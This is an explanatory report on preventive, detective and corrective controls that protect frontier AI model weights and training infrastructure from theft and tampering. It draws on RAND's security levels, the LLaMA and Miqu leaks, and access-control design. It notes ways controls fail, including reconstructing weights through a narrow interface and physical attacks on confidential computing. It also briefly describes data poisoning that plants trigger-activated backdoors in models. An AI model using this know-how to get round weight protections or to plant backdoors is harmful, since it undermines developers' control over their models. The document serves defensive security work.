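# Preventive and detective security controls for AI model weights and training infrastructure

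## Model weights, attackers, and the kinds of security control

Security controls for AI model weights are measures an AI developer uses to try to stop people or other software from copying or altering its trained models without permission. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run or retrain the model. Security engineers commonly sort controls by function. Preventive controls stop an unauthorized act, detective controls reveal it, and corrective controls contain or repair the damage. Most organizations use all three, and for ordinary business systems it is often enough to detect a breach and repair the damage quickly. The balance between detection and prevention matters more for weights because the developer cannot take back a stolen copy.

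### What the weights are and where the copies sit

Training adjusts a model's numbers, called weights, over weeks or months on thousands of chips until the model's outputs are useful. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report whose terms later work on the subject adopted, focuses on the file that holds these weights because a thief who takes it avoids the cost of building the model. Rebuilding a frontier model, meaning one at or beyond the best of its time, means paying for the chips, the data and the research. RAND, a US research organization, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the file needs only the architecture (the structure the weights fit into, which the weights themselves may reveal) and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or pieces of words.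 Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, adds that a thief can remove the safety training the developer added before release.

The file is also large, and much of the defense depends on that. Take a model with one trillion parameters, a parameter being one of the learned numbers. At one byte each, the parameters fill 1 terabyte:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 trillion bits

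Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles the figure, and compressing it to half a byte halves it. At this size, exfiltration, the unauthorized movement of data out of the systems where its owner keeps it, is slower and easier to notice than it is for a document or a password. An AI company's other secrets lack this protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study of the techniques behind AI progress, points out that a person can pass on some valuable techniques in a few sentences of conversation. An engineer can also memorize an architecture, which is impossible with a terabyte of weights.

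Developers usually have more than one copy of a model's weights to secure. RAND distinguishes five environments where models need protection: training, research on the trained model, internal deployment for the company's own use, the public API that customers query, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model itself. In May 2025 Thiergart noted that some researchers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to move them back into data centers. The weights are only as secure as the least protected of these places, since a thief needs only one copy.

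The copies also differ in how much harm they could do. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after a series of security lapses at AI companies in spring 2026, lists variants that developers keep for internal work: "helpful-only" models without safeguards, models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehavior, and versions with extra training in fields such as cyber operations or biology. A thief who took one of these would not have to remove the safety training.

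Training infrastructure holds checkpoints, training code, data and credentials as well as finished weights. Checkpoints are snapshots of the weights, saved regularly during a run so that training can resume after a crash. A late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the final model. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens with which people and programs prove who they are. They have little value in themselves but give access to everything else. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defense against the most capable states, lists research and software among the critical assets. It also lists a model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which an attacker could use to train an imitation.

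### The attackers and the five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as unpatched software and stolen passwords. Others include compromised suppliers, signals that leak from equipment, bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover. The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). The definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse unchanged, specify the people, time and money available for a single operation.

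| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
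| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources | A year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

An insider has far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but starts with legitimate access. RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

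Security levels SL1 to SL5 correspond to attacker categories OC1 to OC5, so a system at SL3 can probably defeat an OC3 attacker. RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose matching attacker could feasibly carry out the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attack vectors were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, which partly explains why SL4 is much more demanding than SL3. RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of their matching attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

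These levels summarize expert judgment, and the feasibility scores are rounded averages of opinion. Each score describes one operation against an average technology company with SL1 defenses, so an attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed than the score suggests. Experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the state attackers, whose best operations seldom become public. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a forum post on the downsides of state-proof security for AI research, quotes RAND as saying that some experts thought the SL3 measures sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

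No developer publishes an audited position on the scale, so outsiders have to estimate. On 30 May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, gave her own estimate that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at a level "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with some measures that resemble SL4. Its example is Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that it allowed only approved programs to run and limited outgoing bandwidth, though it did so at the network level, whereas SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware. The two estimates are consistent with modest progress over the year, and under both, a state that made a serious effort could still obtain the weights.

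### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

RAND's security levels combine different kinds of control. SL3, for example, calls for approval by several people, automated anomaly detection and decoys. Judging whether monitoring is enough requires distinguishing these kinds, usually starting with definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (December 2025) defines preventative controls as those that "reduce or eliminate specific instances of a vulnerability" and detective controls as those that "provide warning of a successful or attempted threat event". Corrective controls offset the consequences after the event. NIST also includes deterrent controls, which dissuade an attacker, and compensating controls, which make up for a weakness in another control.

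NIST's worked example is a database of customers' financial details protected by weak passwords. Stronger identity management and multi-factor authentication tokens are preventive controls. Software that alerts the security team when staff connect to the database without needing to is detective, and a warning banner that threatens prosecution is a deterrent. NIST also wants the database encrypted, so that the data stay protected if someone steals the file system. Encryption protects model weights in the same way. An attacker who takes an encrypted copy without the key cannot use it, so exit, the moment when a usable copy is outside the owner's reach, has not yet happened.

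For model weights, it helps to define security controls by the acts they address rather than by vulnerabilities. A preventive control stops an unauthorized act or makes it infeasible, whether or not anyone notices the attempt. A detective control reveals the act while it happens or afterwards, and limits harm only through the response it triggers. A corrective control contains or repairs the damage, as when an administrator revokes a stolen key. *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a university textbook, gives data backups as its example of a corrective control. A backup restores weights that an intruder has deleted, but it doesn't help if the intruder has copied them.

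Preventive controls include access controls and configuration controls. An access control restricts which people, programs and machines may reach an asset. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to protecting a model from design to operation, recommends several for weights, including permissions tied to a person's role. A configuration control fixes how systems are set up, connected and changed, so that unsafe paths do not exist. For example, if the machine that holds the weights has no route to the internet, nobody can send the file there from that machine, whatever their permissions.

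Access control fails when an attacker steals a valid credential or a malicious employee already has one. Configuration control fails when someone opens a path and forgets it, or leaves a second copy on a server outside the protected area. RAND lists both of those configuration mistakes as ways of bypassing the main security system altogether, and even the strictest list of authorized users does not protect against them. NIST's general catalog of controls, which Thiergart and colleagues follow in their draft standard, also puts access control and configuration management in separate families. The draft places its bandwidth limit on the weight enclave (an isolated set of machines that alone may hold usable weights) under a further family for communications. In a two-way split, that limit fits most naturally under configuration because it is part of how the network is built.

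### Four hard cases

Many real measures seem to belong to more than one class, often because a single product combines several mechanisms. Each mechanism can be classified by asking whether it would still work if nobody read the logs or responded to the alarms.

Two-party authorization requires two authorized people to approve a sensitive action. Suppose an engineer asks to copy a checkpoint, and the system records the request and waits for a colleague's consent. The consent requirement is a preventive control because the copy does not happen if the colleague fails to respond, even if nobody reads the record. The record is a detective control, which can reveal a improper copy only if someone reviews it. If the system instead made the copy at once and asked the colleague to check it the next morning, the rule would involve the same two people but would be purely detective. If the approver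 agrees to every request without reading it, the consent requirement no longer screens out improper copies, and the log is the only remaining control.

An egress limit caps how much data can leave in a given time, and it often comes with an alarm that sounds as traffic nears the cap. The cap is a preventive control because it holds even if nobody responds to the alarm. It prevents a quick theft but only delays a slow one. At 1 million bits per second, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, moving 8 trillion bits takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, so a thief who goes undisturbed for that long still gets all the data. An alarm without a cap neither prevents nor delays theft unless somebody responds.

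Some alarms cut the connection automatically, without waiting for a person to act. These are still detective controls, with a very fast response, because they rely on software to detect the theft, and traffic that the software mistakes for normal work gets through. A cap on traffic slows a theft even when nothing detects it.

A decoy file looks like a set of valuable weights but has no legitimate use, so anyone who opens it is probably an intruder. RAND includes decoys at SL3, under threat detection and response, and Microsoft's *Security control types and functions* also classes them as detective. If nobody monitors the decoy, an intruder can open it, perhaps discover the trick, and go on to the real file. The decoy may still delay him, since under a tight egress limit he could spend weeks moving a terabyte of meaningless numbers. The delay is useful, but it depends on his falling for the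 decoy, which doesn't block access to the real weights.

The audit trail is the hardest of the four to classify because it is a detective control that also deters some of the people it records. RAND's SL3 measures include making employees aware that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, and an employee who knows about the log may decide against stealing. This can work even when nobody reads the log, as long as staff believe somebody does. But the log does not make theft any harder. A US government training course from FedVTE makes the same point about visible cameras and on-screen monitoring notices, which discourage violations but will not stop an incident. Deterrence is weakest against the people who matter most at the upper security levels, such as an agent who expects his own government to protect him, or an outsider using an employee's stolen account, whose actions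 will be logged under that employee's name.

Published tables of controls do not always match this test. Microsoft's table lists least privilege, the practice of giving each account only the permissions its work requires, as a deterrent. Under this test it is preventive, because an account without permission to read the weights cannot read them, whether or not its user fears being caught.

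## What can and cannot be undone after a breach

The value of a detective control depends on how much the response it triggers can recover. The table compares five kinds of loss, from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Loss | What a response can do | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | The bank reverses the charge | Usually little for the customer, though somebody bears the cost |
| Stolen password or signing key | The owner revokes it, which ends its use from then on | Whatever the thief did or copied before that |
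| Tampered model or training run | The developer restores a clean earlier version | The training since then, and any work that relied on the altered model |
| Stolen research insights | Nothing takes the knowledge back | Part of the developer's lead, until the insight goes out of date |
| Stolen weights | Nothing takes the copy back | A complete working model |

### Reversing a charge and revoking a key

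Detection works well against card fraud because banks control the accounts in which the stolen money is recorded. When a customer reports a payment she did not make, her bank credits her account and then tries to recover the money from the merchant's bank, or bears the loss itself. The thief may keep the goods, but the customer usually gets her money back. Banks can therefore let most payments through at once and find many of the fraudulent ones afterwards.

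A stolen password is useful only while some system accepts it, and an administrator can disable it in minutes. A signing key, the secret number a developer uses to mark software as genuine, takes longer to revoke because every computer that relies on it has to receive notice that it is no longer valid. In both cases the thief keeps anything he copied before the revocation.

Revocation works only when the thief has to come back to a system the owner controls, so it can't stop someone who already holds the data. Suppose an intruder copies an encrypted weights file in March and steals its key in May. If the developer changes the key in June, the new key protects the file in the data center, but the old key still opens the intruder's copy. The loss becomes irreversible in May, when the intruder first has a usable copy. If the developer had discovered the March copying in April, it could have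 kept the stolen file unreadable by protecting or destroying the key.

### Tampering and rollback

An attacker can also damage a developer by altering its weights. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on an interview with two of the researchers behind RAND's report on weights, treats this as a separate danger from theft. Altered weights could disrupt a factory that relies on the model, for example, and people tend to accept a computer's output. After this kind of attack, the developer still has its asset and can restore a clean older copy if it kept one.

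Signed checkpoints help detect tampering. When the training system saves a checkpoint, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Before a machine loads the file, it recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. An intruder who edits the stored file cannot produce a matching signature without the key, so the check fails and the machine does not load the file. Blocking the load is a preventive control, and restoring the last good checkpoint is a corrective one.

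Rolling back a corrupted training run costs more the later the developer detects the corruption. Suppose a run costs $1 million a day for 100 days, and an intruder corrupts it at the end of day 30. If the developer notices a day later, it returns to the day-30 checkpoint and repeats one day of training for $1 million. If it notices at the end of day 80, it repeats 50 days for $50 million. In either case, the developer must have kept the day-30 checkpoint and be able to work out when the tampering began.

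A valid signature proves only that the file is the one the training system saved. An attacker who poisons the training data, by planting harmful examples in it, corrupts the model before the system signs it, so the file passes every later signature check. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. Testers who don't know the trigger may never see the behavior.

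In their March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in an isolated staging area until it has gone through automated screening and human review. They concede that the best available defenses are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and list whether robust detection is achievable as an open question. This is the judgment of security practitioners, not a measured failure rate. They would also allow only signed code to run in the weight enclave, which makes it harder to tamper with the weights directly but does not stop poisoned data from shaping them during training.

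Restoring the weights does not undo what people did with the altered model. Code it wrote may already be running in other products, and if the developer trained a successor on its outputs, the developer may have to retrain that model too. Detecting a breach afterwards is therefore much more useful against tampering than against theft, provided someone finds the tampering before others rely on the model.

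### Stolen research insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the fullest study of this kind of loss in July 2026. With help from 20 experts, they applied RAND's framework for securing model weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques behind AI progress. They listed 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels, which correspond to the same five classes of attacker. The experts rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class.

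A developer cannot take back a stolen insight or a stolen file, but the loss of an insight is usually partial. A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it, although a thief without them could sell it to someone who has them. Insights also lose value with time, because others may discover the same technique or a better one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that an insight stays useful for anywhere from weeks to years. They also cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which gives an idea of how fast methods improve.

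A stolen insight can be a greater loss than stolen weights. Weights give a thief what RAND researchers call "immediate, deployable capability", but the researchers consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model, because an insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Someone who stole it before publication could have used it to improve his own models, though it would not have given him a model to run. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

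A leaked insight cannot be taken back, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At their fourth level, encryption separates the compartments, so even an employee planted by a foreign state can reach only one area of research. This limits in advance how much a breach can expose. Weights are harder to divide this way because a model generally needs all its parts together to run.

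### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

The leak of Meta's LLaMA language models shows what happens to weights once they are public. In February 2023 Meta offered the models to approved researchers, and a member of 4chan, an anonymous message board, soon shared the files through BitTorrent. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Members of 4chan were already claiming to run LLaMA on their own machines.

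BitTorrent lets users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single website can take the file down. Meta sent removal requests to the sites it could reach, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and GitHub, which hosts software. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, announced an investigation after Meta asked for the removal of a LLaMA page. On 20 March, Meta (2023) complained to GitHub about a repository, or project folder, named llama-dl and other users' copies of it. GitHub applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 repositories. The complaint covered pages that helped people download the files as well as pages that hosted them, so 403 is not a count of stolen models.

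The requests probably made LLaMA harder to find on well-known sites, but they could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. Two US senators still described the model as "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" in a letter of 6 June, which the Office of Senator Josh Hawley released as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They also asked what Meta had done to track the copies and their use.

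On or about 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model from Mistral, a French AI company, on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. The copy was watermarked (it carried a hidden mark of its origin) and quantized (compressed by storing each number less precisely). A watermark may help a company trace a leak, but it doesn't stop people from running the leaked model.

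Mensch did not demand the files' removal, but suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral apparently had no plans to take the model down. Ten months later, miqudev's page, *miqu-1-70b*, still offered three versions, ranging from 25.5 to 48.8 gigabytes. Other users had meanwhile converted the leaked files to a higher-precision format and built new models from them. One of these, wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, was still available in August 2026, with a warning that it contained leaked weights, and had 28 downloads in the previous month. This is only one derivative, but it suggests that a leaked model can remain available long after most people have lost interest in it.

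Both leaks are better evidence that leaked copies last than that those copies do great harm. The senators listed some misuse of LLaMA, such as automated conversations on Tinder, but most of their letter concerned what might happen later. Miqu was an old model from a company that had already moved on to better ones.

The leaks are also an imperfect guide to espionage. Whoever posted these files wanted them to spread, and the companies learned of it quickly. A state would more likely keep its copy secret, and the researchers SecurityWeek interviewed point out that a capable intruder can copy weights without altering the original, so the owner may never know. But a secret theft may produce few copies. If the police arrest an employee who still has the only stolen drive, they might recover everything. The developer would then have to prove that he had made no second copy, which is very hard,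 so it is safer to plan for a permanent loss.

### An expected-loss example

A simple calculation shows how much permanence matters. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance each year that someone steals a model, and that the theft would cost 100 units. The expected loss, the average over many such years, is:

10% × 100 = 10 units a year

A preventive control that halves the chance of theft saves 5 units. A detective control that reveals every theft after exit leaves the chance at 10%, and what it saves depends on the share of the loss that a response can recover:

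- If 90% is recoverable, it saves 10% × 90 = 9 units.
- If 5% is recoverable, it saves 10% × 5 = 0.5 units.

Detecting a theft and halving the chance of one are equally valuable when a response can recover half of the loss. At equal cost, detection is therefore the better purchase for losses like card fraud, but for losses like stolen weights, halving the chance of theft is worth ten times as much as detection.

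In general, prevention saves *f* × *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of theft, *L* is the loss, and *f* is the fraction by which prevention lowers the chance. Late detection saves *d* × *r* × *p* × *L*, where *d* is the probability of discovering a theft and *r* is the recoverable share of the loss. Prevention therefore saves more when *f* is larger than *d* × *r*. If only 5% of the loss is recoverable, a perfect detector saves no more than a control that lowers the chance of theft by a twentieth, from 10% to 9.5%. A detector that misses half of all thefts saves half as much, or 0.25 units.

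If the developer buys both and 90% of the loss is recoverable, the expected loss falls from 10 units to 0.5. If only 5% is recoverable, it falls to 4.75, and detection adds only 0.25 units to the saving from prevention.

These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured the recoverable share for frontier weights. The example leaves out the money spent on controls and the research time that strict prevention can take up. It also covers only detection after exit. An alarm prevents the loss if it comes early enough for the developer to stop the copying before exit.

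### What late discovery still buys

The example counts one model, but a developer keeps building new ones. An intruder who remains undiscovered after taking the first model may be in place to take the next. Suppose there is an even chance that he would, and that the second model is also worth 100 units. The expected loss rises to:

10% × (100 + 50) = 15 units

Halving the chance of the original break-in now saves 7.5 units. Detection that removes the intruder before the second model is ready saves 10% × (5 + 50) = 5.5 units, eleven times as much as before. Prevention still saves more under these assumptions, but its proportional lead is much smaller. Nearly all of detection's value comes from protecting the second model, because detection recovers little of the loss from the first.

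A developer that discovers a theft late can also warn others. If the intruder came in through a common supplier or a flaw in widely used software, other AI companies can close the same route. The developer can also tell governments and software makers what the stolen model can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, the developer can use its own copy to look for the flaws a thief would find, so that software makers can fix them first. This is one reason some of the harm may still be preventable after the model is stolen.

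Owners of some specialized models can also recover by replacing the stolen model. SecurityWeek gives the example of a bank's fraud-detection model, which a thief could study to learn how to avoid detection. If the bank knows of the theft, it can switch to a model that checks for different signs of fraud, which makes the stolen copy less useful. A stolen copy of a general-purpose model keeps its abilities after the developer releases a new model.

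Attribution, or establishing who was responsible, helps the developer decide what to repair, since an employee who abused legitimate access and a foreign agency that broke in require different fixes. It also gives some idea of the likely harm, because attackers differ in what they would do with a model and how much computing power they have. Governments may use it to prosecute or impose sanctions, which may deter some later thieves.

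### Computing power and the aging of a stolen model

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, so a shortage of computing power could in principle limit the damage, but it does little to stop small-scale use. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, would fit in the memory of eight 140-gigabyte chips, with a little room left for the computation. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an idea of running costs from tests in which models attempted long attacks on simulated networks. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download).

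Large-scale use of a stolen model is harder because serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies on research, takes a great many chips that others also want. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A chip shortage would hinder a criminal group more than a major state or a large AI company, which may already have the chips. A thief without enough chips can still keep the weights and use them more widely after getting more.

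While he waits, the model loses its advantage over models that anyone can download. Estimates of how far these open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, suggest how long this takes. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January, compared with around three months in its October 2025 estimate. The May gap on its index, which combines many tests, was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

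The lag seems somewhat longer in cyber operations. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

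Epoch's general figure of four months may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. It argued that public tests understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two, which would make the gap nearly eight months. On these estimates, someone who steals a model on its release day has it for roughly four to eight months before others can download a comparable one. Stealing it two months before release would add two months.

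These are averages from past releases, and a particular model could keep its lead longer. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The estimates also do not cover the special versions that developers keep for internal work, which may have no public equivalent.

As a model ages, its theft does less harm but is no easier to undo. If aging cuts the loss in the earlier example from 100 units to 40, halving the chance of theft saves 2 units a year and late detection saves 0.2, so prevention still saves ten times as much. Aging can even reduce the value of detection, because a thief may already have had most of the benefit by the time the developer discovers the theft six months later.

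A model that has fallen behind the frontier can also still do harm. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A thief with a model of similar ability could do the same, even if better models existed by then.

The aging of a stolen model would offer the least protection if the model could do AI research largely by itself. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft standard mainly for a developer close to having such a model, because it could speed up the development of its successors. A thief with enough chips could use a lead of a few months to build a better model, and would then no longer depend on the stolen one.

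## Controls on who can reach the weights

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to test whether extra training helps a frontier model answer medical questions more accurately. She needs to run the model, adjust it and measure the results, but she doesn't need a copy of the weights. Access controls are meant to let her do this work without being able to take the weights. The same controls apply to an intruder who has taken over her account.

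### Permission to use the model

From SL2 upward, RAND (2024) recommends that staff who work with the weights log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, and use it again after as little as a minute. A thief who has learned a researcher's password cannot log in without the device. But if he has planted software on her laptop, he can wait until she logs in and then act through her session.

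The system next checks what her role allows. At SL1, RAND accepts a few broad roles, such as engineering and human resources, so a recruiter's stolen account does not give access to the weights, but an engineer's might. At SL2, only employees with relevant work have access, which can still be the whole development team. RAND applies the same restriction to the code and configuration files that protect the weights, since someone who can edit those files may be able to grant themselves access. Least privilege limits access to people whose jobs require the weights, so it cannot keep out a researcher who works with them.

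Her permission should also expire. At SL3 nobody has persistent access, and staff have to renew their permissions periodically. Suppose she needs the model for two four-hour sessions a week. If her permission covered only those sessions, her account could reach the weights for 8 hours a week, about 5% of the 168 hours that permanent permission would allow. Expiry stops a thief who tries a stolen credential between sessions, and it removes permissions left over from finished projects. It does little against an intruder who is already on her laptop and can wait for the next session.

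Finally, a second person has to approve access to the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs access authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and obtains a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An intruder who controls only the employee's account would still need this authorization, and so would an employee who meant to steal the model.

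Two-party authorization fails if the two people collude, or if the requester deceives the approver about what her code does. It also fails if there is a way around it. RAND's examples are a system feature that forces a code change through without review, and an engineer who opens files directly instead of using the standard tools. Anthropic's report listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work that remained in May 2025. It did not say how many exceptions there were or whether any affected the weights, so outsiders cannot judge how complete the control was.

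RAND's SL3 measures add a review by security staff before any sensitive action, and RAND accepts that this may cause a significant delay. The reviewers are outside the research team, which helps if researchers are too quick to approve each other's requests for access to the weights.

### A narrow interface instead of a file

Even after her request is approved, the researcher should not receive the file. At SL3, RAND recommends that even authorized users have no direct read access to any copy of the weights, because anyone who can read the file can easily copy it. They work instead through an interface, a program that accepts certain requests and returns only certain results. For example, the researcher only needs to send and receive text to ask the model medical questions.

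Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) is more difficult because it depends on the model's internal calculations. RAND suggests giving trusted researchers two functions. The first takes a researcher's text in numerical form, runs it through the model and returns the final layer's output. The researcher compares this with the desired output and calculates gradients, numbers that show which changes would reduce the error. The second function takes these gradients, works backward through the model and returns the gradients for the input. RAND expects this to support fine-tuning without showing researchers the weights.

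Designing such an interface safely is hard. A function that returns a single weight may look harmless, but a user can call it repeatedly until she has them all. RAND similarly warns that an engineer could work out the weights from the output of code that lets users choose their own measure of the model's error. The security team has to consider what someone could learn from millions of calls as well as from one. A well-designed interface stops a dishonest employee, or an intruder using her account, from simply copying the file, but a flaw in it could still let either of them obtain the whole model.

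Some research cannot be done through a narrow interface. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, needs full access to the weights. For more flexible work, RAND suggests two other arrangements. Researchers can run any code in an environment that limits total output, or work in a closed room on an isolated network, with no storage devices going in or out. The closed room gives researchers the most freedom, but it costs more and is difficult to provide for many people.

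Occasionally someone needs another full copy of the weights, for instance to set up a new data center. RAND recommends that several people approve each such copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

### Encryption in storage and in use

The machine that runs the experiment has to load the weights from storage, where the developer should keep them encrypted. RAND calls for encryption of at least 128-bit strength at SL1 and 256-bit at SL2. At SL2, it also calls for the developer to keep all keys in a key management system, which stores them securely and releases them only after authentication. This is probably the more important change, since an attacker is far more likely to steal a key than to break either kind of encryption.

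Encryption at rest prevents a thief who takes a drive but not the key from reading the weights, so at SL5 RAND rules out any backup way to recover keys. A developer that loses a key therefore loses that copy of the weights, but this is a smaller problem than theft if the developer has another copy.

Ordinary encryption also stops protecting the weights when the model runs, because the chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Anyone who controls the machine at that point may be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It works roughly as follows:

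1. The chip contains a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
2. When the chip starts, it records a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a protected key.
3. A separate server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If both are correct, the server sends the key for the weights over an encrypted connection.
5. The chip decrypts the weights only inside its protected area.

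The signed proof is called attestation. If an intruder has changed the software, the fingerprint no longer matches and the server withholds the key. The administrator can still switch the machine off but should not be able to read the weights, even with full control of the operating system. This protection is especially useful in a rented data center, where the administrator works for another company. Confidential computing does not help if the approved software leaks the weights.

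The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, although RAND described it in mid-2024 as not yet ready for production. Commercial AI chips now offer versions of it. Research published since 2025 has shown that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat some widely used forms of confidential computing with fairly cheap equipment. Chipmakers have generally replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks.

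### Fewer copies and fewer people

A thief who finds a forgotten copy on an old server can bypass all these controls, so RAND treats centralizing the copies as a prerequisite for many other security measures. At SL2, RAND allows untracked copies on internal servers if the developer either prevents copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the weights may be stored in only a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make further copies. Machines that hold the weights may not run less secure applications or serve other organizations. RAND's guide to protecting the AI lifecycle also recommends a central inventory of models in production, which makes a forgotten copy less likely.

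Centralization works for weights because they are a distinct file, unlike the research insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied.

RAND also wants fewer people to have access. Its SL3 benchmark sets three limits:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights in the environment with limited output.
- 50 people may use the isolated network with direct access.
- 20 people may make copies.

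The risk of a compromise grows with the number of people who have access. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, whether through bribery, blackmail or a stolen account, the chance that at least one of *n* people is compromised that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With two-party authorization, if any colleague may approve a request, an attacker must compromise at least two of them.

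| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

Cutting the group from 100 to 20 reduces the chance that it includes one compromised person by a factor of about 3.5, and the chance that it includes two by a factor of about 16. Two-party authorization is therefore much stronger in a small group. Choosing the approver at random would help further. In a group of 20, an attacker who controlled the requester and one colleague would get that colleague as approver once in 19 requests on average.

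The 1% figure is invented, and assuming independence understates the risk, because an attacker who finds a flaw in the laptops that all 20 people use could take over several accounts at once. The interface and the other controls may still stop an attacker who has compromised two people.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to something like the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces make the choice easier, because many people can then use the model without being able to copy it. That seems right for the researcher's medical experiment, but it helps less with interpretability researchers whose tools require direct access to the weights.

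### The weight enclave

Thiergart and colleagues combine most of these controls in the weight enclave of their draft SL5 standard (version 0.1, March 2026). The enclave is part of a larger research network with no connection to outside networks, and each enclave must fit in a single facility. The enclave is reserved for work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training, fine-tuning, interpretability and running the model. Other research, including experiments that AI models write and carry out, happens in the wider network.

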